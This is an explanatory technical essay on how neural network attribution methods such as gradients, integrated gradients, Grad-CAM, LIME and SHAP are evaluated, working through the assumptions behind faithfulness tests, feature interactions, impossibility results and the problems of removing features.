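# Failed assumptions in the evaluation of neural network explanations

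## What explanation evaluations measure and what they assume

A neural network computes an output from an input by passing numbers through many layers of simple operations. Training on examples sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next, and a large network has billions of them. People can seldom tell from the weights why a particular input led to a particular output, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations afterwards. An attribution, a very common kind of explanation, is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a given output. A feature can be a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of loan applications.

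*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. An image classifier gives this photograph one score for "tiger cat" and another for "boxer", a breed of dog. An attribution for the "tiger cat" score assigns a number to each region of the picture, and software usually displays these numbers as a coloured overlay, called a heat map or saliency map. Attributions can also be made for text. If a classifier rates film reviews from negative to positive, an attribution for the sentence "The acting was superb but the plot dragged" might give "superb" a large positive score, "dragged" a negative one and "the" a score near zero. These scores look sensible, but evaluators want to know whether the classifier really relied on those words.

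### How attribution methods work

In what follows, f(x) is the output score under study and xᵢ is feature i of the input x.

The methods that need the least computation use the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives input times gradient, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Among the many variants, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.

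A gradient describes the function at one point only, and the function may happen to be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a straight line. The line runs to the input from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Their integrated gradients give feature i the score

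(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation map, applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map Aᵏ, a coarse grid showing how strongly a pattern appears at each place. For each feature map in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, written ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Software stretches the resulting map, perhaps 14 by 14 cells, over the image. On the photograph of the two animals, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same picture for both.

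*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Neuron k passes the share Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ to neuron i in the layer below, where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of a connection. Conserving the total does not determine a unique explanation. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves it but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so that no feature could ever count as evidence against the prediction.

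Removal methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers a patch of the image and records f(x) minus the score of the covered image. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts removed and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on those copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. With d features the exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations, so beyond about 20 features software has to sample.

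Attention weights are another candidate explanation for the output of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer uses these weights to mix information between words, and a researcher can display them as a heat map without further computation. Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain the output.

Feature attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Users therefore need a way to tell which attribution to believe.

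### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion paper that organised much of the later debate, argues for separating two properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Lending raises a similar problem. US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that there are now proposals to generate those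 reasons with attribution methods.

Human approval is a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and perform better at their task, while learning nothing about how the model reaches its decisions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, a classical program that outlines sharp transitions in an image without access to any network, and found that its pictures looked strikingly like the output of some popular saliency methods.

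Evaluators cannot compare each attribution with the correct one, because nobody knows what it is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to write down the right scores would not need an explanation. Evaluators also cannot substitute labels made for another purpose, such as boxes that annotators drew around objects. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also marked pixels on the leaf. The network may well have used the leaf, so a score outside the box does not prove that the attribution is wrong.

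That leaves indirect tests, in which an evaluator changes the input or the network and checks whether the explanation, or the output, responds as it should if the explanation is faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned this approach because every test they could think of failed to distinguish artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Most of the field continued to use indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that these proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

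### Five assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg grouped the existing tests by the assumptions their results depend on, and found three. All three assumptions refer to a model's "reasoning process", roughly the computation that leads from input to decision. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of a reasoning process and no standard way to compare two of them.

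The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. It also implies that an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful if its decisions differ from those of the model it explains. The step from same predictions to same reasoning is doubtful, because one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and both will give the same products.

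The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. They add that it is awkward to apply to language, because one cannot change a word by a small amount.

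The *linearity assumption* is that some features matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of one another. Its corollary is that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Evaluators rely on this assumption when they erase the top-ranked words and expect the decision to change, or erase the bottom-ranked words and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the literature uses the assumption, but they expressly decline to endorse it.

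Erasing features also requires an assumption that is not on their list. This *removal assumption* is that the output on an input with features removed shows what those features did in the original input. A photograph with a black square on it is a different input, and it may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. As *Back to the Baseline* (2025) recounts, Hooker and colleagues objected that an evaluator then cannot easily tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered.

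The last of the five, the *parameter-sensitivity assumption*, comes from Adebayo and colleagues. It is that a faithful explanation should change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, because the weights hold everything the network learned. Their test re-initialises the layers, either cumulatively from the output downwards or one at a time, and measures how similar the new explanation is to the old. They present it as a sanity check. A method that fails is useless for tasks that depend on the weights, such as debugging, but a method that passes has only met a minimal requirement.

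The model assumption and the parameter-sensitivity assumption can conflict. Under the first, two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation, whatever their weights, but under the second, changing the weights should change the explanation. Both can hold only when changing the weights also changes the function. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network with more freedom than its task requires can compute the same function with different sets of weights. Randomising all the weights almost guarantees a different function, so the test of Adebayo and colleagues avoids the conflict in that case, but a small change to a few weights might not change the function.

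| Test | Assumption it relies on | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Explain two models that make the same predictions | Model | The explanations differ |
| Run a simple model that serves as the explanation | Model | Its decisions differ from the original model's |
| Move the input slightly | Prediction | The explanation changes a lot while the output hardly changes |
| Remove the top-ranked features (comprehensiveness) | Linearity and removal | The output hardly drops |
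| Keep only the top-ranked features (sufficiency) | Linearity and removal | The output drops sharply |
| Compare the output change that the scores predict with the observed change (infidelity) | Linearity, plus removal if the change deletes features | The mean squared gap is large |
| Replace the learned weights with random ones | Parameter-sensitivity | The explanation stays much the same |

A result in the right-hand column is evidence against the explanation only if the assumption in the middle column is true of the model being tested. If the assumption is false, a faithful explanation can fail the test and an unfaithful one can pass.

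### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature uses one word for three different properties, which can conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of definitions of such properties, lists two of the three.

Sensitivity to the input is how much an explanation E changes when the input changes slightly. The usual measure is max-sensitivity, the largest value of ‖E(x*) − E(x)‖ over all inputs x* within a distance r of x. Evaluators generally want it to be low, but Subhash and colleagues add that if the model's output changes quickly, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. Sensitivity to the weights, which evaluators want to be high, is the distance between the explanation of the trained network and that of the same network with random weights.

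The third meaning is a yes-or-no condition, an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a counterexample that shows how much the meanings of sensitivity differ. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, so Sensitivity(a) requires that x get some credit. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method fails this test, while integrated gradients give x a score of 1, the full change in output. Yet the gradient explanation gets the best possible max-sensitivity score, zero, for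 perturbations smaller than 1, because the gradient stays zero throughout that range. If the function has a weight w, so that f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx), changing w from 1 to 3 also leaves the gradient at 2 unchanged, although a negative w would alter it.

### The linear model as a point of comparison

All five assumptions are most plausible for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The gradient is w at every input, so changing the input does not change a gradient explanation, and its max-sensitivity is zero for any radius. An input-times-gradient explanation does change, but within a radius r it changes by at most r times the largest absolute weight. This bound never exceeds the largest change in output within the same radius.

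Removing features works equally well. Setting feature i to its baseline value changes the output by wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ), whichever other features have already been removed. For example, with f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the input (2, 1) and a baseline of zero, the output is 5. Removing x₁ lowers it by 6, removing x₂ raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. Because the order of removal does not matter, the Shapley value of each feature is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Single-feature occlusion, integrated gradients and an unpenalised LIME fit with enough samples all give the same value. Relevance propagation, in the linear form that Bach and colleagues prefer, gives wᵢxᵢ plus an equal share of b. Methods that disagree widely on deep networks therefore give nearly the same values on a linear model.

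Infidelity is also zero. Shanklin and colleagues write it as the average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², where φ is the attribution and I is a random change to the input. When φ = w, both terms equal w·I, so their difference is zero for every I.

The model assumption also holds for linear models. Suppose w·x + b and v·x + c are equal on all inputs. Setting x to zero gives b = c, and setting one feature to 1 and the rest to 0 then gives wᵢ = vᵢ. Two linear models that always agree therefore have the same weights and bias, so any change in the weights changes the function. It also changes the gradient, as the parameter-sensitivity assumption requires.

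Evaluation has some problems even for linear models. The gradient and the removal score can rank features differently. With weights 3 and 2, inputs 0.5 and 2, and a baseline of zero, the gradient ranks the first feature higher, but removing the first feature lowers the output by 1.5 and removing the second lowers it by 4. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient describes the effect of a small further change, while removal describes the effect of the feature being there at all. The randomisation test can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues observe that input times gradient on a random linear model yields a noisy version of the input image, which a viewer could take for an unchanged explanation. Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem. If two features are always equal in the data, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) give the same prediction on every real example but opposite attributions.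 None of these problems comes from non-linearity, so finding them in a deep network does not show that non-linearity is to blame.

### Counterexamples and degrees of faithfulness

Deep networks are far from linear, and a determined researcher can nearly always find an input on which a given method breaks one of the assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg saw a trend of papers that did this and then declared the method unfaithful, which they called unproductive. They describe strictly faithful interpretation as a "unicorn", arguing that an explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and must differ from the computation on some inputs. If they are right, researchers could have predicted these negative results without running the experiments.

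They ask instead for a graded notion of faithfulness, which would let a researcher call a method faithful enough to be useful. The grade could apply to a particular model and task, so a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It could also apply to a region of the input space, even one as small as a single input. They do not supply a formal measure, leaving it to the field as a central challenge.

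This argument is persuasive against an isolated counterexample. It is much weaker against a finding that a method's output barely depends on the weights of any network tested, because that failure affects more than a few odd inputs. How often and by how much an assumption fails matters more than whether someone can make it fail once.

Grading also assumes an agreed scale, which the field still lacked in November 2026. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the measures infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the definition of "faithfulness" leaves the relation it names partly unspecified, and that the purpose of an explanation has to help specify it. On that view, a lender who must give reasons for refusing a loan and an engineer looking for a bug could both be right to use different measures.

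## Whether features contribute independently

An attribution amounts to a forecast for every possible removal. If "superb" has a score of 0.6 and "moving" a score of 0.3, then deleting both words should lower the output by 0.9. The linearity assumption is what licenses this addition. As Sarpong and Commey point out, LIME, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, all produce explanations of the same form,

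g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output at the baseline and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The methods differ only in how they compute the scores. If the network does not behave like such a sum, no choice of scores makes g right for every removal.

### Saturation and interaction

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), or 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. Suppose x₁ and x₂ indicate whether a film review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for the top score. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), leaving aside whether zero is a fair replacement value.

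Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone changes nothing, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both features, so the gradient method gives the scores (0, 0). Integrated gradients follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope for each feature is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so each feature gets 0.5. Shapley values also give each feature 0.5, because whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, and the scores are averaged over both orders.

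Neither answer predicts the effects of all three removals, and no other pair of scores can, because the first removal requires φ₁ = 0, the second requires φ₂ = 0, and the third requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. A better attribution method of the same kind would not help, because it would still give each feature only one number.

The example combines saturation, a flat part of the function, with interaction, a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Either can occur without the other. The function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue against the gradient saturates but has only one input, so there can be no interaction. A sum of curved functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) is also non-linear, yet removing feature 1 lowers the output by f₁(x₁) − f₁(x′₁) whatever happens to feature 2. For the effects of separate removals to add up, a model only has to be additive, not linear. Additivity is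 not enough for the gradient to give the effect of a removal, because the slope of a curve at one point does not determine the drop to the baseline.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define an interaction formally. A set of features interacts if f is not a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. For two features, four evaluations can reveal it:

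f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x′₂) + f(x′₁, x′₂).

The four-point difference is always zero for an additive function. In the example, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the minus sign indicates redundancy. The four points have to be some distance apart because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero almost everywhere. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) notes that interactions in these networks occur where the gradient jumps, and that no test at a single point can find them.

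### Infidelity depends on the choice of removals

If no scores are exactly right, evaluators can still compare how wrong they are. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced infidelity for this purpose in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the drop in output that the scores predict for a random change I to the input, I·φ, and the actual drop, f(x) − f(x − I). The definition doesn't specify the distribution of I, and in the example, the choice of distribution determines which scores have the lowest infidelity.

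| Removals the evaluator uses | Gradient, scores (0, 0) | Integrated gradients and Shapley, scores (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, each half the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| First, second or both, each a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always both | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the gradient is wrong only for the double removal, by 1, so its infidelity is (0 + 0 + 1)/3. The scores (0.5, 0.5) are off by 0.5 for each single removal, which gives (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3. If the double removal has probability p, the two infidelities are p and (1 − p)/4, so the gradient has the lower infidelity only when p is below 0.2. When all three removals are equally likely, scores of (1/3, 1/3) reduce the infidelity to 1/9, and the interaction between the features prevents any further reduction.

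Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the perturbation I always removes every feature, any complete attribution is optimal. If I is a vanishingly small step in one feature, the gradient is optimal. If I removes whole features one at a time, the optimal scores multiplied by the input are the occlusion scores. If I removes random subsets with a particular weighting by size, the same product gives the Shapley values. An infidelity figure therefore means little without the distribution of I.

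*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) studies the same dependence in trained networks. It defines a method as satisfying Sensitivity-n if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output when those features are removed. Occlusion satisfies this for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfy it when n is the total number of features. The paper proves that the five methods it studies all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives a related result from three common axioms. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies them equals input times gradient plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear.

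Ancona and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from this ideal by removing random sets of pixels or words, 100 sets of each size per input, and correlating the summed scores with the resulting drops in output. For occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, in every experiment. On one handwritten digit, deleting pixels in the order given by occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients lowered it more. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution. On a shallow film-review classifier, by contrast, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every set size, because the network had in effect learned to add up words. So a network with non-linear units can still satisfy the linearity assumption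 on a particular task, and an evaluator can check whether it does.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the baseline can be a set of inputs, with the average output over the set replacing f(x′). "Linear" here means only that, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

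The user in the theorem wants to know how the output behaves when feature j varies within a distance δ of its current value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. The user has to decide which of two possible behaviours the output has, using only the attribution.

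A further premise is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval of width 2δ, as an all-black image or a training set normally does. Another is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and follow any two-piece linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second premise.

The conclusion is that every rule for guessing the behaviour from the attribution obeys

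specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule is right, taken over all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the same measure for models with the second behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. "Random guessing" refers to rules like these, which ignore the model entirely and still reach the bound.

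An attribution score that satisfies completeness does not determine how a model's output responds to a small change in the feature. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet raising the feature slightly above 1 increases A's output and lowers B's. The full proof shows that any score can occur with any local behaviour, because the function can bend as much as necessary away from the input. A single feature has no others to interact with, so this failure comes from curvature alone and can also affect additive networks.

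Because the guarantee is about the worst model in the class, it doesn't show how often trained networks resemble model B. For the simple polynomials axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tested how well each method could be used to judge whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. On the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was near chance, but those tests were about single pixels, which few users would ask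 about.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. On a linear model, all the methods recover the behaviour exactly. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, since that is what it measures. Attribution scores can also be used to answer questions about the baseline itself, because completeness guarantees that they add up to the change in output when every feature is removed. A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

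### How much additive explanations miss

The share of explanations that leave out an interaction is hard to estimate. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) counted how often interactions appeared, but in ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. They fitted a random forest and three boosted ensembles to each of 28 tabular datasets, then explained 50 predictions per model with an algorithm that looks for interacting pairs of features. The text reports interactions in about 71% of the 5,600 explanations, but the paper's own tables add up to 36%. The share was 51% for random forests, 46% for boosted trees of depth three, 33% for depth two and 15% for depth one. Trees of depth one cannot combine features, so some of the detections are false. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlated data, but the non-linear step that turns a summed score into a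 probability may also have contributed.

In one example of an interaction between features, a random forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic a 96% chance of survival. Second class lowered that chance by 7 percentage points when the explanation procedure introduced his ticket class before his age, but raised it by 48 points when the procedure introduced his age first. A Shapley value averages over such orders, which hides the fact that the effect of his ticket class depended on his being a child.

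The evidence is more direct for language models. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the two words are favourable only together. Masking "never" turns the model's prediction negative. The SPEX method fits a formula with extra terms for combinations of words. To test a formula, Kang and colleagues mask random sets of words and measure how well it predicts the model's output. They use R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average. By this measure, SPEX beat additive methods by up to 20%.

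Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *ProxySPEX* with a method that needs less computation. They tested a small film-review classifier, two eight-billion-parameter Llama models that answered questions, and CLIP, which matches images to captions. For the additive formula they used the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. The formula with interactions was 15% to 25% more faithful on average, and it kept improving as the number of masked inputs grew, while the LASSO levelled off. This is good evidence of interaction, because both formulas were fitted to the same masked inputs and more data cannot enable an additive formula to represent interactions. The evidence still depends on the removal assumption, since a review with half its words masked is an unusual input.

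Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that SHAP's R² on such tasks is below zero, worse than always predicting the average. Only part of this poor fit is due to interaction. For example, if three redundant words are all present and f = min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃), each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. Over the eight possible masks, these values predict the output with an R² of −0.9, while the best additive formula reaches 0.43. Interaction accounts for the gap between 0.43 and 1. The rest of the shortfall arises because Shapley values have to match the output with all words and with none, while most of the masks in the test keep only some of the words.

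*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) considers polynomials made of two overlapping products, each containing two thirds of the d features. It computes the smallest total error that per-feature scores can achieve across all subsets of inserted features. This total grew exponentially with d, whereas using one score per product reduces it to zero. The paper attributes the error to correlated features, but the theorem involves no data, and products of features are interactions. The exponential growth is also less alarming than it sounds, because the total covers 2ᵈ subsets. Giving every feature a score of zero already limits the total to 2 · 2^(d/3), which for 12 features is 32 across 4,096 subsets. The average error per subset therefore shrinks as d grows.

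### Additive explainers on additive predictors

If interaction were the only problem, additive methods should succeed on models that are additive by design. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests this with models whose output is a sum of known terms, so the correct contributions are known. When a term contains several features, the test compares the term's value with the sum of those features' scores, so a method is not penalized for splitting an interaction arbitrarily.

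On three tabular datasets, with both additive neural networks and sums of smooth curves, the cosine distance between SHAP's explanations and the correct contributions never exceeded 0.003, where 0 means the same direction. LIME's distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, ranged from 0.27 to 0.96. Partial dependence, which averages the output over the data while holding one feature fixed, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, SHAP's distance rose to 0.05 and LIME's was 0.25.

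SHAP's success is expected, because when no feature belongs to two terms, the Shapley values of the features in a term sum to that term's contribution. The other methods' errors must have a different source, such as fitting a straight line to a curve or choosing the wrong neighbourhood. An evaluator who saw these errors in a deep network could easily mistake them for effects of interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas. On these, the errors of all five explainers, including SHAP, grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions.

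An earlier paper, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), compared explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models with the models' own structure, and found that LIME and SHAP explained some instances inaccurately even for these models. But Carmichael and Scheirer object to studies that treat regression coefficients as the correct scores, because LIME rescales the data and SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so a sound explanation can differ from the coefficients.

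### What a sum can do, and what interaction scores add

Defenders of attribution can reply that a summary need not predict every removal to be useful, just as an average is useful even when no member of the group has that value. Ancona and colleagues take roughly this view, saying that the methods partly explain non-linear models and that occlusion and integrated gradients capture different aspects. The optimality results of Yeh and colleagues support this view, since each method is the best available summary for some set of removals. The reply is sound as long as the user is asking about those removals.

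Features often do not contribute independently. The three functions below all output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and they have the same Shapley values.

| Function | What it means | Drop if x₁ goes | Drop if both go | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Either feature is enough | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Each feature adds half | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
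| min(x₁, x₂) | Both features are necessary | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | +1 |

Suppose the output is the decision to refuse a loan and the features are two faults in the application. In the first row, correcting one fault still leads to a refusal, whereas in the last row it is enough to get the loan. The scores are the same in both cases, but the interaction in the last column differs.

An interaction score can have the opposite sign from the features' combined effect. Tsang and colleagues discuss a review containing "bad" and "awful". Each word is negative, but together they are less negative than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is positive. A method that reports this interaction score as the pair's contribution marks "bad, awful" as favourable. Tsang and colleagues instead add only the group's features to the baseline and measure the change in output, f(group present, rest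 at baseline) − f(baseline), which gives the pair the expected negative score.

The number of evaluations needed rises quickly with the size of the combinations. Testing all pairs of n features takes on the order of n² evaluations, and testing all combinations of up to d features takes on the order of nᵈ. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods could handle only about 20 features. Their method handles about 1,000 by assuming that few combinations matter, but it still needs about 20,000 model calls for an input of 100 features. Butler and colleagues observed in two tasks that an important combination usually contains smaller important ones, and they used this to cut the number of calls about tenfold. Their formulas need around 200 terms to stay accurate, which is a lot for a person to read.

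The alternative is to train a model for which the assumption is true. Neural additive models use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. Sometimes this does not hurt performance. On three clinical datasets in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, every additive model did better than an ordinary dense network. Additive models do not help explain a transformer, which provably cannot represent one. They do make it easier to compute explanations with guarantees, such as a smallest set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the others take. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli and Elboher (2026) prove that once a model allows interactions, even if each involves only a fixed number of features, finding such a set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete, and takes exponential time in the worst case. They recover much of the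 efficiency only by restricting the interactions further.

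## Whether removing a feature shows what it did

Even with an additive model, an evaluator who removes a feature has to replace it with something, because a network only accepts complete inputs. Removing the feature doesn't reliably show what it did if the network reacts to how unusual the altered input is, or if the replacement itself carries information.

### How a deletion curve works

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes the procedure that most removal tests share. The software sorts the features by attribution score, highest first, and divides them into equal groups. It replaces the first group with the baseline, runs the network and records the output for the original class. It then replaces the second group as well, and continues until only the baseline is left. Plotting the output against the share of features removed gives a deletion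 curve, which should fall steeply at the start if the attribution is faithful.

Evaluators usually reduce the curve to one number. One option is the area under the curve (AUC), where lower is better. Another is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, write as

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)].

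Here N is the number of inputs, ŷ is the class the network predicted for the original input xᵢ, and x̃ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is that input with its top k% of features altered. For a single k, the formula gives the average drop in probability, which is the same quantity as comprehensiveness. Averaging over all the steps gives the literal area.

Suppose a classifier gives a three-word review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing the words in one order lowers this to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the drops from 0.9 are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their average is 0.57. Another order gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, with an average drop of 0.33. Both orders end at 0.2 because all three words are gone by then, so the first has the higher average only because the probability falls earlier.

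### Inputs that training does not cover

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right on the training examples, but it constrains the output very little for an input unlike them, such as a photograph that is half grey. Suppose that feature x₁ lies between 1 and 2 in every training example, and that an evaluator removes it by setting it to a baseline of 0. Take any network f and add the term c · ReLU(1 − x₁). This term is zero on all the training data, so the training error is the same for every value of c. But when the evaluator sets x₁ to 0, the term shifts the output by c. Since c can be any number, the training data cannot determine the measured effect of removing x₁.

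A linear model does not have this freedom, because if the features vary independently enough in the data to determine the weights, the weights also determine the output at zero. In a real network, something other than the data must determine c. *Back to the Baseline* cites an argument by Hase and colleagues that the output on such inputs depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on the random numbers used to start training.

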